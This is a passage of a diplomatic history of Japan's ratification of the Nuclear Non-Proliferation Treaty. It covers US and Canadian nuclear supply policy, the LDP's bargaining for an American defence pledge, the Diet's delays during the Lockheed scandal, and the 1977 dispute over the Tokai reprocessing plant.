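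At the July staff meeting, Pollack said members of Congress were asking why the administration did not require Egypt and Israel to join the treaty before supplying them. Kissinger replied that the Israelis did not want that. He said he would be delighted to require every customer to ratify if that became American strategy. His adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt objected that insisting on membership would rule out other ways of stopping countries that refused to join. The administration never adopted the requirement.

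The Under Secretaries Committee described terms for the proposed nuclear sales to Egypt and Israel that went beyond ordinary safeguards. The United States would not promise to consider supplying highly enriched uranium, and it would have a say in where the two countries stored or reprocessed their plutonium. They would have to protect the material from theft and confirm that they would not use it in any explosive, even a "peaceful" one. After criticism in Congress, the administration also demanded safeguards on every nuclear facility in each country, including those the United States had not supplied. Israel then backed away, perhaps because it did not want inspectors at Dimona, the reactor it used for its weapons programme. American and Egyptian officials did not reach an agreement until August 1976, after Japan had ratified the treaty.

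A country could no longer expect to avoid inspections by staying outside the treaty. In July 1975 the American embassy in Tokyo reported that U.S. efforts to tighten controls had "largely mitigated" earlier Japanese doubts. The Foreign Ministry had already cited the change in its January paper, which noted that the United States was reportedly demanding stricter safeguards from Egypt and Israel than the NPT required.

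The comparison helped the treaty's supporters less than they suggested. The new conditions made it harder for a country with secret or uninspected plants to buy American reactors, but Japan had almost nothing outside safeguards. Washington was also still willing to sell to non-members that accepted enough inspection. Moriyama could have kept arguing that Japan would qualify on those terms, although the tightening made them less certain to last.

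### The Foreign Ministry's case for joining

The ministry's United Nations Bureau drew up its table of arguments on 30 August 1974, with columns for points in favour, points against and notes. Most of the notes helped the case for joining. For example, beside the objection that Japan would lose its "freehand" on nuclear arms, the officials noted that it could withdraw on three months' notice. They listed agreements, including SALT and limits on underground nuclear tests, in answer to the complaint that disarmament had made no satisfactory progress. They did not mention India's test or the reactor sales to Egypt and Israel, although the ministry had told the Americans weeks earlier that both were helping the treaty's opponents.

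The January 1975 paper openly argued for ratification. Its cover note said that readers could use the contents for any purpose but should not name the source, so the ministry evidently expected them to repeat its arguments elsewhere. The officials now cited India's test, but as a reason for Japan to ratify quickly and help contain the damage.

They gave technical co-operation as much weight as fuel. Japan would increasingly want advanced foreign technology that could also contribute to weapons, and they thought suppliers would hesitate to provide it while Japan's position on nuclear arms was unclear. This argument was stronger than the one based on the contract clause because it did not depend on any existing rule. A supplier could weigh Japan's commitments however it liked when deciding whether to share sensitive technology.

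Their evidence of preferential treatment was weaker. They cited American and Soviet promises to give NPT members priority for the technical assistance the two countries financed through the IAEA. Such help mattered chiefly to countries starting a nuclear programme, while Japan wanted commercial fuel and advanced technology. Three months later, in April 1975, the administration had still not settled on a benefit for NPT members. Kissinger and other officials on the Verification Panel, a White House committee on arms control, were discussing export credit that was cheaper by perhaps one percentage point. When someone pointed out that Congress would have to approve it, Kissinger joked that this was "the best negative assurance I know of".

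The ministry argued that joining would confirm Japan's standing as a peaceful country in Asia. Officials also wanted Japan to ratify in time for the May 1975 review conference, but that deadline cannot explain why Japan ratified a year later.

The ministry argued that Japan did not really have the "free hand" its opponents wanted. The 1974 table called it "nothing more than an illusion". In the January paper, officials said it was of little use in bargaining because the three non-nuclear principles and the likely reaction of Asian neighbours made a Japanese bomb virtually impossible in the near future. Nixon had taken the opposite view when he told Satō that delay would keep potential enemies worried. Delay might have worried China, but the ministry was asking whether Japan could obtain anything in return, and its opponents could point to few gains from four years of waiting apart from the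 understanding on inspections.

The officials admitted that nobody could exclude a Japanese bomb in the long term, and pointed to the treaty's withdrawal clause. This argument was useful inside the LDP but awkward to combine with the promise that ratification would make Japan's intentions clear to suppliers. If Japan still depended on American fuel, withdrawal would also have put that supply at risk just as the country announced that it wanted a bomb. Leaving would have become harder as Japan used the treaty to build more reactors.

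The ministry wrote both papers to support a decision it favoured, so they are poor evidence that concern about reactor fuel decided the matter for ministers, but they do show which arguments officials thought would persuade sceptics. In January the ministry wrote that the disadvantages of staying out "may increase in the future", and it described no American warning that they had already increased.

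### Canada, the suppliers' group and the warnings of 1975–76

Canada reacted more strongly than the United States because India had used a Canadian reactor. It announced tougher safeguards for its nuclear exports in December 1974, and by March 1975 the CIA was describing its policy as a refusal to make nuclear deals with any country that had not ratified the NPT. Taken literally, that policy covered Japan, which bought Canadian uranium. Canada explicitly required Italy and South Korea to ratify the treaty as a condition of supply. For Japan, O'Mahoney cites only an earlier scholar's conjecture that access to Canadian uranium had influenced its decision to ratify. There is no known Canadian ultimatum to Japan, though Japanese officials could see what Canada was demanding of other countries and draw their own conclusions.

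Washington organised the main exporters into what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to stop them competing for sales by offering weaker safeguards. Iklé and Lord, in *Action Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, proposed starting with seven countries: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They warned that Japan might dislike a small, "cartel-like" meeting, and the State Department's East Asia bureau wanted a larger one for that reason. Kissinger chose the small group in September 1974. Japan became a founding member, although an American official still described the country as cautious in April 1975.

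Japan was therefore helping to write export rules while still outside the treaty they were meant to reinforce. The voluntary guidelines, which the group approved in autumn 1975, called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and for IAEA safeguards on a list of nuclear exports. France had refused to sign the NPT and opposed requiring safeguards on all of a customer's facilities, so the group could not insist that customers join the treaty.

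Japanese companies nevertheless came to believe that their nuclear fuel supplies depended on ratification. In February 1976 the American embassy reported that industry had become "convinced that future nuclear material supply is related to action on NPT". The head of the trade ministry's atomic energy division said that companies were "alarmed" by the strictness of the rules on exports to non-members. These reports are the best evidence that concern about fuel affected Japanese calculations, because they describe what the companies feared and not just what officials wanted them to fear. But the trade official spoke while the government was trying to get the treaty through the Diet, so he had reason to stress the danger.

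Two American officials implied that Japan might face difficulties if it stayed out of the treaty, but neither said that the United States would stop supplying its reactor fuel. In September 1975 Kissinger told the Japanese government that ratification would "simplify a number of other matters", including exports of certain nuclear materials and equipment to Japan. Early in 1976 Iklé told a group of visiting Diet members that it would be "much easier" to keep the support of Congress and the public for dealings with NPT members. Three of the Diet members sat on the lower house's foreign affairs committee, which was then considering the treaty.

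The United States may have made a threat that went unrecorded. In October 1974 Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs (1974) told its embassy in Tokyo that the Americans had been unforthcoming with the Japanese, and wondered whether they had set conditions on nuclear co-operation that Australia did not know about. But the Australian officials were speculating, and were having trouble finding out what American policy was. In August, American officials had privately discussed attaching conditions to supply, but the messages they are known to have sent Tokyo afterwards were much milder.

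They may have judged that a hint was enough. An explicit threat would have confirmed the charge that Japan was subordinate to the United States and embarrassed the Japanese politicians who supported the treaty. A general warning about Congress let those politicians present ratification as prudent energy policy. A Japanese government representative made that case to the lower house's foreign affairs committee, saying that suppliers had become stricter with countries outside the treaty since India's test and that Japan's nuclear power industry would suffer if the country did not ratify.

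## The American defence pledge and the vote in parliament, 1975 to 1976

Concern about reactor fuel could persuade power companies, but not the LDP members who cared most about defence. Joining the treaty meant relying on the United States for nuclear protection, and in the spring of 1975 American promises in Asia looked weak. North Vietnamese forces were closing in on Saigon, the capital of a government the United States had defended for years, and they took it on 30 April. President Ford had been in office for only eight months, and the party's security specialists wanted assurance that he stood by his predecessors' promises before they let the treaty go to the Diet.

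Miki could not overrule them. He led one of the smaller LDP factions, the organised groups that competed for the party's leadership. Party elders had chosen him as a compromise prime minister in December 1974, after Tanaka resigned over his financial dealings. Frankel (1977), in *Domestic politics of Japan's foreign policy*, notes that Foreign Minister Miyazawa belonged to Masayoshi Ohira's faction, which had helped bring Miki to power and supported him throughout the ratification process. Miki therefore had an ally outside his own faction to present the treaty to the party.

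According to Kazuhara, the LDP began discussing the treaty on 31 January 1975, a week after Miki announced that he meant to ratify it. In February the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's association, called for early ratification and pointed out that 82 states had already joined. By early April the LDP had still not agreed.

### What Miyazawa brought back from Washington

Miyazawa visited the United States from 9 to 13 April. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's talking points for him, *Foreign Minister Miyazawa-Secretary of State Kissinger* (1975), list national security and the NPT as separate subjects. On the NPT, he was to explain how ratification was progressing and discuss the coming review conference. The talking points do not suggest offering ratification in return for an American promise. The bargain was between the government and its own party, whose security specialists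 would consent to the treaty if Miyazawa came home with a renewed pledge.

Miyazawa and Kissinger agreed on three points on 11 April. First, they recognised that the security treaty served both countries' long-term interests and that American nuclear forces were an important deterrent against attacks on Japan. Second, Kissinger said that the United States would continue to honour its pledge to defend Japan against armed attack "by either nuclear or conventional forces". Third, Miyazawa told Kissinger that Japan would go on performing its duties under the treaty. The first two points appear in the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Opening Statement regarding the Minister for Foreign Affairs Miyazawa's Visit* (1975), which Miyazawa prepared for LDP leaders. The third appears in the ministry's *Prime Minister Miki* (1975), a brief for Miki's own visit that summer.

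Miyazawa told party leaders on 14 April that the two governments had discussed the subject thoroughly before he left Tokyo, and that he had raised it with Deputy Secretary Ingersoll on the first day of talks. He had brought written notes to the meeting with Kissinger, and both sides had confirmed the wording. But according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *NPT Issue* (1975), he wanted to pretend that "all discussions were conducted orally". The minutes do not give his reason, but he probably feared that opposition parties would demand to see any written text and ask what else the two governments had put on paper. They would have had grounds for suspicion, since Satō and Nixon had signed a secret minute on nuclear weapons in Okinawa less than six years earlier.

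Miyazawa also told the party that Ford had reaffirmed the three points. The White House memorandum of their meeting on 12 April, which the Japanese brief misdates to the 22nd, records something much vaguer. Ford said he was pleased to reaffirm "our relationship" and the closeness of the two countries' co-operation, and Miyazawa thanked him for the reassurance. They then discussed the Emperor's forthcoming visit and the American ambassador's golf. Neither man mentioned a nuclear attack or the NPT. Ford may well have meant to endorse what Kissinger had said the day before, but for the moment only Kissinger had backed the exact terms.

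The 1960 security treaty already committed the United States to act against an armed attack on Japanese territory, whatever weapons the attacker used, and Johnson had given Satō his assurance in 1965 and repeated it in 1967. Kissinger said only that the United States would *continue* to keep its pledge. He did not promise more forces, or a nuclear response to any particular kind of attack. Miyazawa gained an agreed formula from a new administration that explicitly named nuclear attack. It came after Nixon's opening to China and during the collapse of South Vietnam, and LDP members who had watched those events valued a new promise more than a ten-year-old one with the same content.

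The government could also describe the formula differently to different listeners. Deputy Minister Okawara told the party leaders on 14 April that the talks had clarified several points, but advised them to tell outsiders, including the Diet, that Japan and the United States had reconfirmed earlier decisions and made no new ones. That description was accurate, and it would help keep the opposition from attacking the treaty as part of a new military bargain.

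### What the party asked for in return

Arita, chairman of the LDP's research commission on national security, and Kitazawa, chairman of its commission on foreign affairs, did most of the bargaining on 14 April. Both said that the party's leaders had approved sending the treaty to the Diet, but Arita warned of harsh opinions lower in the party. Some members were also annoyed that earlier joint meetings, poorly attended because of an election campaign, had left decisions to the chairmen.

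Arita wanted the American president to make the defence pledge publicly. Of the demands made that week, this was the one most clearly tied to consent to the treaty. He had already told Miki that he hoped the prime minister's visit to the United States would produce a joint statement based on Miyazawa's talks, and that he wanted to settle the party's position on the NPT on the assumption that it would. Miki had agreed. Arita now asked Miyazawa to at least tell the joint party meeting on 18 April that he was preparing such a statement, and Miyazawa said he understood.

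Arita also made a more delicate request, about the three non-nuclear principles. He said many of his colleagues strongly supported having only two, which would have dropped the ban on letting nuclear weapons into Japan. He accepted that the government must keep all three in name to avoid stirring up the country, but he wanted it to interpret them "in accordance with the directions of the two". He was particularly worried that the ban, which he said had originally covered only land, was spreading to Japanese waters, and he thought the coming revision of the law of the sea would be a turning point. Governments were then negotiating over whether coastal states could claim twelve nautical miles of territorial sea instead of three. With a twelve-mile limit, several straits used by American warships would become entirely Japanese waters, and a ship carrying nuclear weapons through them would break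 the third principle.

Arita also said he had privately told Prime Minister Miki that "this point" needed clearer treatment, and that Miki had agreed but asked him not to repeat it outside. It is unclear from the minutes which point Miki had in mind. If he meant the ban on nuclear weapons, he had secretly agreed to weaken a policy that he defended in public. But Arita had just been complaining about the weakness of Japan's arrangements for emergencies, and Miki may have agreed only to improve those.

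Those arrangements mattered to Arita because he thought Japan's security depended on its own efforts as well as American ones. He said that the National Defence Council, the body of ministers that considered defence policy, had little significance, and cited the American National Security Council as a model. He wanted the government to decide in advance what it would do in an emergency. He also said that the ministries did not co-operate at all.

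Kitazawa said that a treaty on paper was not enough and that Japan had to carry out its obligations on self-defence and on American use of bases in a spirit of mutual trust. He thought the government should also consider the introduction of nuclear weapons from that point of view. Miyazawa answered that he had invited Defense Secretary Schlesinger to Japan at the Japanese defence minister's request, and that the two could discuss the protection of sea lanes.

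The two chairmen differed in emphasis on civil nuclear power. Kitazawa thought that Japan was well behind West Germany and would lose nothing by joining the treaty and receiving foreign help. Arita raised the argument that inspection on a par with Euratom, the government's main achievement in Vienna, was meaningless until Japan had a working inspection system of its own. He wanted scholars who opposed ratification to help build one, and Miyazawa to promise improvements at the closed meeting on the 18th.

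Okawara called on three more senior figures the next day. Yasuhiro Nakasone, now the party's secretary-general, had doubted the treaty as trade minister and gave the ministry the most trouble. He said that the NPT should aim to stop nuclear-weapon states from attacking states without such weapons, and that the ministry had not explored the question enough. He had raised the question with Kissinger in November 1974. He told Okawara that ratification depended on Japan's diplomatic efforts and the review conference's resolutions.

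Etsusaburō Shiina, the party's vice-president, had a different doubt, having heard that Washington gave Japanese ratification a low priority. Arita had asked Miyazawa much the same thing the day before, and Miyazawa had replied that the Americans seemed reluctant to speak out but probably wanted Japan to join. Seven weeks earlier, Ingersoll had formally asked Japan to ratify as soon as possible. Okawara told Shiina that the Americans were holding back to avoid being accused of interfering in Japanese politics. The treaty's supporters were still having to deal with the effects of Nixon's private advice three years after he gave it.

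The table sets out what became of the main demands.

| Demand | Who made it | Position when Japan ratified in June 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| A public American pledge in a statement by Miki and Ford | Arita | Met in August 1975 |
| A looser reading of the ban on introducing nuclear weapons | Arita, with some support from Kitazawa | Not met in public; committees of both houses had reaffirmed the ban |
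| A stronger defence council and plans for emergencies | Arita | Not met; Japan replaced the council in 1986 |
| Closer military co-operation with the United States | Kitazawa | Under discussion; the first joint guidelines followed in 1978 |
| A better domestic inspection system | Arita | Still being built |
| A promise by nuclear-weapon states not to attack states without such weapons | Nakasone | Not met |

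In practice, Arita may have had more of what he wanted on nuclear weapons than he could say. The Japan Times, describing papers declassified later, reports that in 1975 Japan was believed to be letting American ships with nuclear weapons call at its ports under a secret agreement. When Japan extended its territorial sea to twelve miles in 1977, it kept the three-mile limit in five straits, which left a channel of international water through each. That solved the problem Arita had described, although the April 1975 minutes do not show that his request led to it.

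### Nakasone's condition and the review conference

Nakasone's request conflicted with the pledge Arita wanted. A nuclear umbrella works only if an enemy believes the protector might use nuclear weapons. In Europe the United States was prepared to use them first if Soviet and allied armies were winning a conventional war, and most of the Soviet Union's allies had no nuclear weapons. An unconditional promise never to use nuclear weapons against such states would have removed part of that threat. In Asia it would have ruled out a nuclear response to a North Korean invasion of the South. Kissinger had already pointed out the difficulty such a promise posed for the military balance with the Warsaw Pact. Nakasone acknowledged this but said Japan's position differed from that of NATO members such as West Germany. Okawara replied that a conference resolution had to suit every country.

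The Foreign Ministry looked for wording that would satisfy Nakasone without weakening the American nuclear umbrella. Non-aligned countries wanted to add a protocol to the NPT on the non-use of nuclear weapons. The ministry had described this in its talking points for Kissinger as a radical move that Japan should help to restrain. It drafted its own resolution, which is summarised in its record of Okawara's talks with LDP leaders. The draft stressed the nuclear powers' responsibility for the security of other states and supported Security Council Resolution 255, the 1968 promise of help for victims of nuclear attack. It also asked nuclear-weapon states to refrain from threatening or using nuclear or non-nuclear weapons "in accordance with" the United Nations Charter.

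Because the Charter forbids aggression but allows self-defence, that last phrase would have left the United States free to use nuclear weapons in defence of an ally. The resolution also treated nuclear and conventional force alike, so it would have added little to what the Charter already required. Kazuhara's office noted that the draft met Nakasone's request "to some extent", and that the office did not know whether the Americans would support even this. The Americans told Miyazawa's party that they understood Japan's feelings but thought it tactically awkward to present the resolution too early.

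The government submitted the treaty to the Diet on 25 April, ten days before the conference opened in Geneva. Okawara had wanted it submitted by then. Japan's delegates told the conference that its conclusions would bear closely on the Diet's decision and that the Japanese people were watching. According to JAEA, they argued for a balance of responsibilities between states with and without nuclear weapons. After India's test, they urged every country, inside the treaty or not, to refrain from any nuclear explosion. They also pressed the nuclear powers to carry out their disarmament duty, and asked nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty, meaning France and China, to help protect states that had given up such weapons.

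JAEA credits Japan with getting its views on non-proliferation and peaceful uses into the final declaration. On security, the Foreign Ministry told Miki in July that Japan could be satisfied with the result, which had helped the case for ratification. But the only gain the officials listed was that the declaration drew attention to an American and British decision to stand by their 1968 promise. That promise concerned help after an attack, and Japan already had it before signing the NPT. Nakasone had told Okawara that the important promise was one not to attack. If he had held to his condition, he would have opposed ratification after the conference. The United States first gave a qualified promise not to attack in June 1978, two years after Japan had joined.

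### Miki and Ford exchange assurances in public

Miki met Ford in Washington on 5 and 6 August 1975. Ford was unimpressed by their private talk and told Kissinger and Scowcroft the next day that Miki seemed to have wanted it "mostly for prestige", according to a source note in the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Documents on East and Southeast Asia, 1973–1976*. Miki had good reason to want prestige, because his hold on his party was weak. He also obtained the assurance Arita had asked for, as a public promise from the president using the wording Kissinger had agreed to in April. In the White House's *U.S.-Japan Joint Announcement to the Press* (1975), Ford assured him that the United States would keep its commitment to defend Japan against armed attack, whether nuclear or conventional.

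In the paragraph on nuclear weapons, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, Miki also publicly "expressed his intention to proceed with the necessary steps" towards ratification at the earliest opportunity. Tanaka's negotiators had refused to include such a promise in 1973. Now the treaty was before the Diet, and the same document contained the defence pledge the party wanted from Washington, so Miki could present the two commitments as a fair exchange between allies.

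The LDP's specialists asked for the pledge because Japan depended on American protection and would find it harder to replace after joining the NPT. They wanted to make that dependence safer. The pledge secured their consent to a step that Miki and the Foreign Ministry had already decided to take. It benefited Japan, but it was not new, and the United States would have gone on defending Japan even if it had stayed out of the treaty. Ford and Kissinger did not threaten to withdraw the pledge. Japan's motives could be put down to either reward or pressure, but neither fully explains the exchange.

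### The Diet puts the treaty off twice

Before Miki reached Washington, the Diet had already put off a decision on the treaty. On 19 June 1975, eight weeks after receiving the treaty, it carried the matter over to a later session. Months of argument inside the LDP had used up most of the parliamentary year, leaving the government little time. The session ended in early July, and the lower house would have had to approve the treaty by early June to be sure of using the rule that lets its decision stand after thirty days.

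Miki's officials advised him to present the delay favourably if Ford asked about it. He could say that the treaty needed sufficient discussion and wide public support, that public interest was high, and that his government was determined to ratify at the next session. The point about support had some basis. Kitazawa had said in April that the party had argued in secret but the Diet would argue in public, so the government needed a consensus that would persuade people that joining was the better course. Miki had said the same.

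The next session opened on 11 September, and on 17 December the Diet postponed the treaty again. By then the government had made progress with the opposition. Kazuhara's chronology records that a delegation from the Socialist Party, the largest opposition party, promised ratification during a visit to the United States in November. The LDP held barely half of the seats in the upper house, so if the opposition had voted against the treaty, a few LDP rebels or absentees could have defeated it there. Socialist support weakened the LDP's hard-liners, and the government did not need Communist votes.

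Miki's allies also sought help abroad. Gregory Clark, a former Australian diplomat, recalls in his memoir *Life Story* that he suggested an Australian statement in favour of Japanese ratification, and that the Australian ambassador in Tokyo strongly advised against it as interference. A day or two later, someone important in Miki's faction asked the ambassador for such a statement. Canberra issued one, and Miki's people asked for another. Clark may overrate the effect of his own idea, but the request makes sense because Australian encouragement could strengthen Miki without suggesting that he was obeying the United States, Japan's protector.

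### The vote in the Lockheed spring

The lower house took the treaty up again on 5 March 1976, during a major political scandal. A month earlier, a United States Senate subcommittee had exposed alleged bribes by Lockheed, the American aircraft maker, to high Japanese officials. Miki wrote to Ford on 24 February to ask for help in disclosing the officials' names. On 12 March the Cabinet accepted an arrangement for sharing information. In April a confidential adviser to Miki asked Kissinger's staff whether powerful politicians were involved. Kissinger refused to give him anything outside the channel the two governments had set up through the American Justice Department.

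The scandal delayed the treaty because opposition parties, demanding disclosure, boycotted much of the Diet's business for weeks. The speakers of the two houses brokered a settlement on 21 April. The lower house's foreign affairs committee approved the treaty six days later, and the full house followed on 28 April. That speed suggests that by then the boycott was delaying the vote more than disagreement over the NPT was.

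The Lockheed scandal also threatened the treaty by weakening Miki. His pursuit of the names angered colleagues who feared where it would lead, and in May Shiina began canvassing the other faction leaders about removing him. Frankel describes Miki as fighting for his political survival in the later stages of ratification. He invited newly elected members to private dinners in small groups and stopped others in corridors and lobbies to ask for their support, which was unusual for a Japanese prime minister.

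The upper house's committee approved the treaty on 21 May and the full house on 24 May, the last day of the session. The thirty-day rule could not yet have secured approval without the upper house's vote. Had the house not voted, the treaty would have had to wait for another session under Prime Minister Miki, whose party was trying to replace him. Tanaka's arrest in the Lockheed scandal in July made that struggle worse, and Miki resigned in December.

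Both committees attached resolutions, which JAEA prints in full. They called on the government to observe all three non-nuclear principles faithfully "in any circumstances", including the one Arita had wanted to loosen. They also asked it to appeal for a ban on all nuclear tests, for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and for nuclear powers not to use or threaten force against states without nuclear weapons. Nakasone had demanded this last point, but the resolutions only asked Japan to argue for it. At home, the committees wanted a proper inspection system built quickly and a stable supply of nuclear fuel.

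The resolutions made it easier for opposition members to support the treaty, and hawks could tolerate them because they were not laws. Both committees also asked Japan to work for nuclear-weapon-free zones, although the government was already resisting one in its own region. The Japan Times reports that at a United Nations meeting of experts in Geneva in 1975, Japan had argued against a zone in Northeast Asia because it might interfere with the movements of American warships.

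### The ratification statement and Ford's reply

The Cabinet decided on 1 June 1976 to ratify the treaty, and Japan deposited its instruments of ratification in London, Moscow and Washington on 8 June. Some critics had wanted conditions in the ratification itself, and Frankel reports that it took some effort to persuade them that international law did not allow this. In fact, states can attach reservations to many treaties, but one that altered Japan's main duties under the NPT would have invited objections from the other parties. The government instead put its views in another statement, which it issued alongside the instruments and which was not binding.

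Much of the government's new statement repeated the one from 1970, including the complaint about discrimination, the appeal to France and China, and the insistence that nobody obstruct the peaceful nuclear activities of members without nuclear weapons. On disarmament, the government now named a comprehensive test ban as a goal. It did not mention reprocessing or claim that the United States had made any promise about it.

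In the passage on security, Japan asked for less when it joined the treaty in 1976 than when it signed in 1970. In 1970 it had said that nuclear-weapon states must not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them. In 1976 it urged all states to refrain from the threat or use of force, with nuclear or non-nuclear weapons, in accordance with the UN Charter. This was close to the formula that officials had drafted for the review conference, and it was compatible with the American nuclear umbrella.

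The government also left out the right to withdraw, which it had pointedly noted in 1970, and reaffirmed to the world its policy of rejecting nuclear arms. A year before this omission, the Foreign Ministry had been pointing the LDP's doubters to the withdrawal clause. Hiroshi Ota, who was in charge of scientific affairs at the ministry during the final stage in the Diet, later said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the treaty's political advantage was that Japan could declare it would "forever give up the possibility of becoming a nuclear country".

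Ford had responded on 24 May, the day the Diet finished its work, saying that ratification "should also facilitate Japan's peaceful nuclear endeavors" and increase its influence on nuclear arms control. He hoped that other countries would follow Japan's example. Ingersoll had held out the same rewards in February 1975, in similarly general terms. Ford did not promise fuel, technology or the right to reprocess American-supplied fuel.

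## Reprocessing rights after ratification, 1976 to 2026

When Japan ratified the NPT, it had almost finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai, on the coast north-east of Tokyo. The plant cost about $200 million and could in principle handle 210 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Japan wanted the plutonium for fast breeders, reactors that can make more plutonium than they burn. But almost all the spent fuel for Tokai had come from the United States as enriched uranium, and the US government had kept a say in what Japan did with it.

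### What Japan held in June 1976

The United States had a say in Japanese reprocessing under the nuclear co-operation agreement that the two governments signed in February 1968, four months before the NPT opened for signature. The United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium that a list of Japanese power reactors would need. But Article VIII, in the text published by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, allowed Japan to reprocess American fuel in its own plants only after the two governments made a "joint determination" that safeguards would work there.

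Washington had a veto in practice because it could withhold its half of the determination. But the clause allowed it to refuse only if inspectors could not do their job, not because it had come to dislike plutonium as a fuel. Gerard Smith, President Jimmy Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, and senior State Department officials Richard Holbrooke and Joseph Nye acknowledged in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (1977) that American rights "relate exclusively to judging safeguards effectiveness at Tokai".

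Article IV of the NPT does not mention reprocessing or require suppliers to consent to any particular use of their fuel. Japan's statements on signing and ratifying the treaty gave only its own interpretation. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's 1969 list of what Japan had won, its 1974 table of arguments and its January 1975 paper do not mention reprocessing either. The Diet committees had only asked the government to work toward securing a stable supply of fuel. None of these records contains an American assurance that Japan could reprocess.

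Japan had reason to expect American consent to reprocessing, because the United States had encouraged it in earlier years. Expecting that consent, Japan had already spent $200 million when American policy changed.

### A change of policy in Washington

In May 1976 President Ford said that ratification should make Japan's peaceful nuclear work easier. But on 28 October, less than five months after Japan ratified, he announced that the United States would no longer regard reprocessing as necessary and inevitable. He said reprocessing should go ahead only if there was sound reason to think the world could overcome the risk of proliferation. He also asked other countries to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment plants for at least three years.

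Ford lost the election five days later to Carter, who had campaigned against the dangers of plutonium. Vice-President Walter Mondale visited Tokyo at the end of January 1977 and told Takeo Fukuda, now prime minister, that plants able to produce weapons-grade material were "simply bomb factories". Costello's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2003) quotes the remark from the American record of the talks. In February an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat in Austria that it was a mistake to think plutonium from power reactors was unfit for weapons, according to a cable described in The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013). The warning contradicted one of the arguments for Tokai, that its plutonium would be of little use in weapons.

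In March Fukuda sent Ryukichi Imai, a nuclear industry executive who advised the Foreign Ministry, to Washington. According to a State Department summary quoted by Costello, Imai argued that Japan had signed the NPT to obtain the benefits of Article IV, which the United States now seemed about to deny, and that it had developed Tokai under American guidance. He said a sudden change of mind by the United States would cause distrust. By mid-May a Japanese official was publicly hinting at American bad faith.

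The complaint was reasonable, but it is the best evidence that Japan had no private promise. Imai had every reason to cite one, but he appealed instead to a general article and to past encouragement. His account of why Japan had joined also suited his purpose in 1977. Before ratification, the Foreign Ministry had written about fuel, technology and Japan's reputation, and had not presented the right to separate plutonium as the main benefit of joining.

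On 7 April Carter announced the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing at home. He also said he did not want to impose his will on countries such as Japan. This pleased Fukuda, but lower-ranking officials then contradicted it, which disturbed him.

A week later Imai and Hiroshi Ota of the Foreign Ministry met Nye and his colleague Lawrence Scheinman to propose a deal. The US State Department's record, *Non-Proliferation and Reprocessing in Japan* (1977), includes Imai's written draft. Japan would publicly support Carter's view that plutonium was linked to weapons and was not yet an economic fuel. In return, the United States would sell Japan an extra three-year stockpile of enriched uranium, help it acquire its own enrichment capacity, and stop objecting to shipments of spent fuel to Europe. Both countries would agree to confine plutonium technology to the United States,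 the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan.

The Americans welcomed Japan's public support and were willing to discuss fuel supplies, but they would not agree to Imai's proposal for a "frankly discriminatory" rule about who could have plutonium. The rule would have put Japan in the favored class, although Japan had complained for ten years that the NPT divided the world into two classes.

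The two sides also discussed the 1968 clause, which the Americans hoped Japan would not force them to apply because they would have "extreme difficulty" finding that safeguards could work at Tokai. In his draft, Imai proposed keeping the main principles secret and asked the United States to "refrain from invoking" the clause. He would not have needed to make that request if Washington had already promised to let Japan reprocess.

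### How American diplomats argued for a compromise

Fukuda raised the plant with Carter twice and publicly called it a matter of "life and death" for Japan. He was exaggerating, since Tokai was a pilot plant and Imai had already conceded that Japan did not need plutonium fuel soon. But Fukuda had a political problem at home. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher warned Carter in April that the Japanese press saw the dispute as an attempt to deny a resource-poor country its energy independence. He also called the LDP's right wing "strident" about Tokai, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018). Many of the treaty's opponents had come from that wing, and a ban on running the plant would have let them say that ratification had brought Japan nothing.

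From 27 June to 11 July, American and Japanese experts examined fourteen ways of running the plant. Most were meant to avoid producing pure plutonium. The favoured technique was "co-processing", which leaves the plutonium mixed with uranium so that it can fuel a power reactor but cannot be used directly in a bomb. The experts estimated the changes could cost between $240 million and $2.2 billion, and found that none was a foolproof barrier to diversion.

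Mike Mansfield, who had just arrived as ambassador, cabled on 12 July that the repercussions of the dispute would be "long lasting, severe, and widespread" and that further delay would harden both sides. Carter wrote on the cable that he would personally speed up a compromise. The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) credits Mansfield with changing the president's mind. He certainly hurried the decision, although American officials had been looking since April for a way to run the plant experimentally.

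At the end of July Smith and colleagues set out three options for Carter.

| | First use of the plant | Estimated extra cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Normal reprocessing of a limited amount of fuel, as a test of advanced safeguards | About $15 million | No alternative to normal reprocessing afterwards |
| Option 2 | Normal reprocessing of about 70 tonnes, followed by a major co-processing experiment | $49 million to $380 million | Japan would separate pure plutonium for a time |
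| Option 3 | Co-processing only, after modification | $57 million to $400 million | Long delay, and an appearance of Japanese submission |

The ranges are wide because it was uncertain whether to count interest on the idle plant and whether Japan could get plutonium elsewhere while it waited. Smith and his colleagues recommended Option 2. They admitted that Option 3 fitted American policy best, but it would have invalidated the French contractor's warranties and required more of Japan than the 1968 clause allowed. It would also have treated Japan worse than Western Europe, where the United States was not insisting on co-processing. Equal treatment with the Europeans had been Japan's main demand in Vienna, and it was now also an argument against Option 3 in Washington.

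NPT membership helped Japan here. US officials needed reasons why consenting to reprocessing at Tokai would not oblige them to consent elsewhere, and one was that an NPT party had already built the plant. Their other reasons included the plant's small size and its link to an existing research programme. Membership alone did not secure such treatment. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, and the United States still pressed it to give up a reprocessing plant it planned to buy from France.

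Co-processing also had critics. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, pointed out that a country with a suitable plant could separate the mixed product, possibly within days. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told Carter that no technical solution was very good, that Tokai was bound to look like an exception, and that everything would depend on the political conditions.

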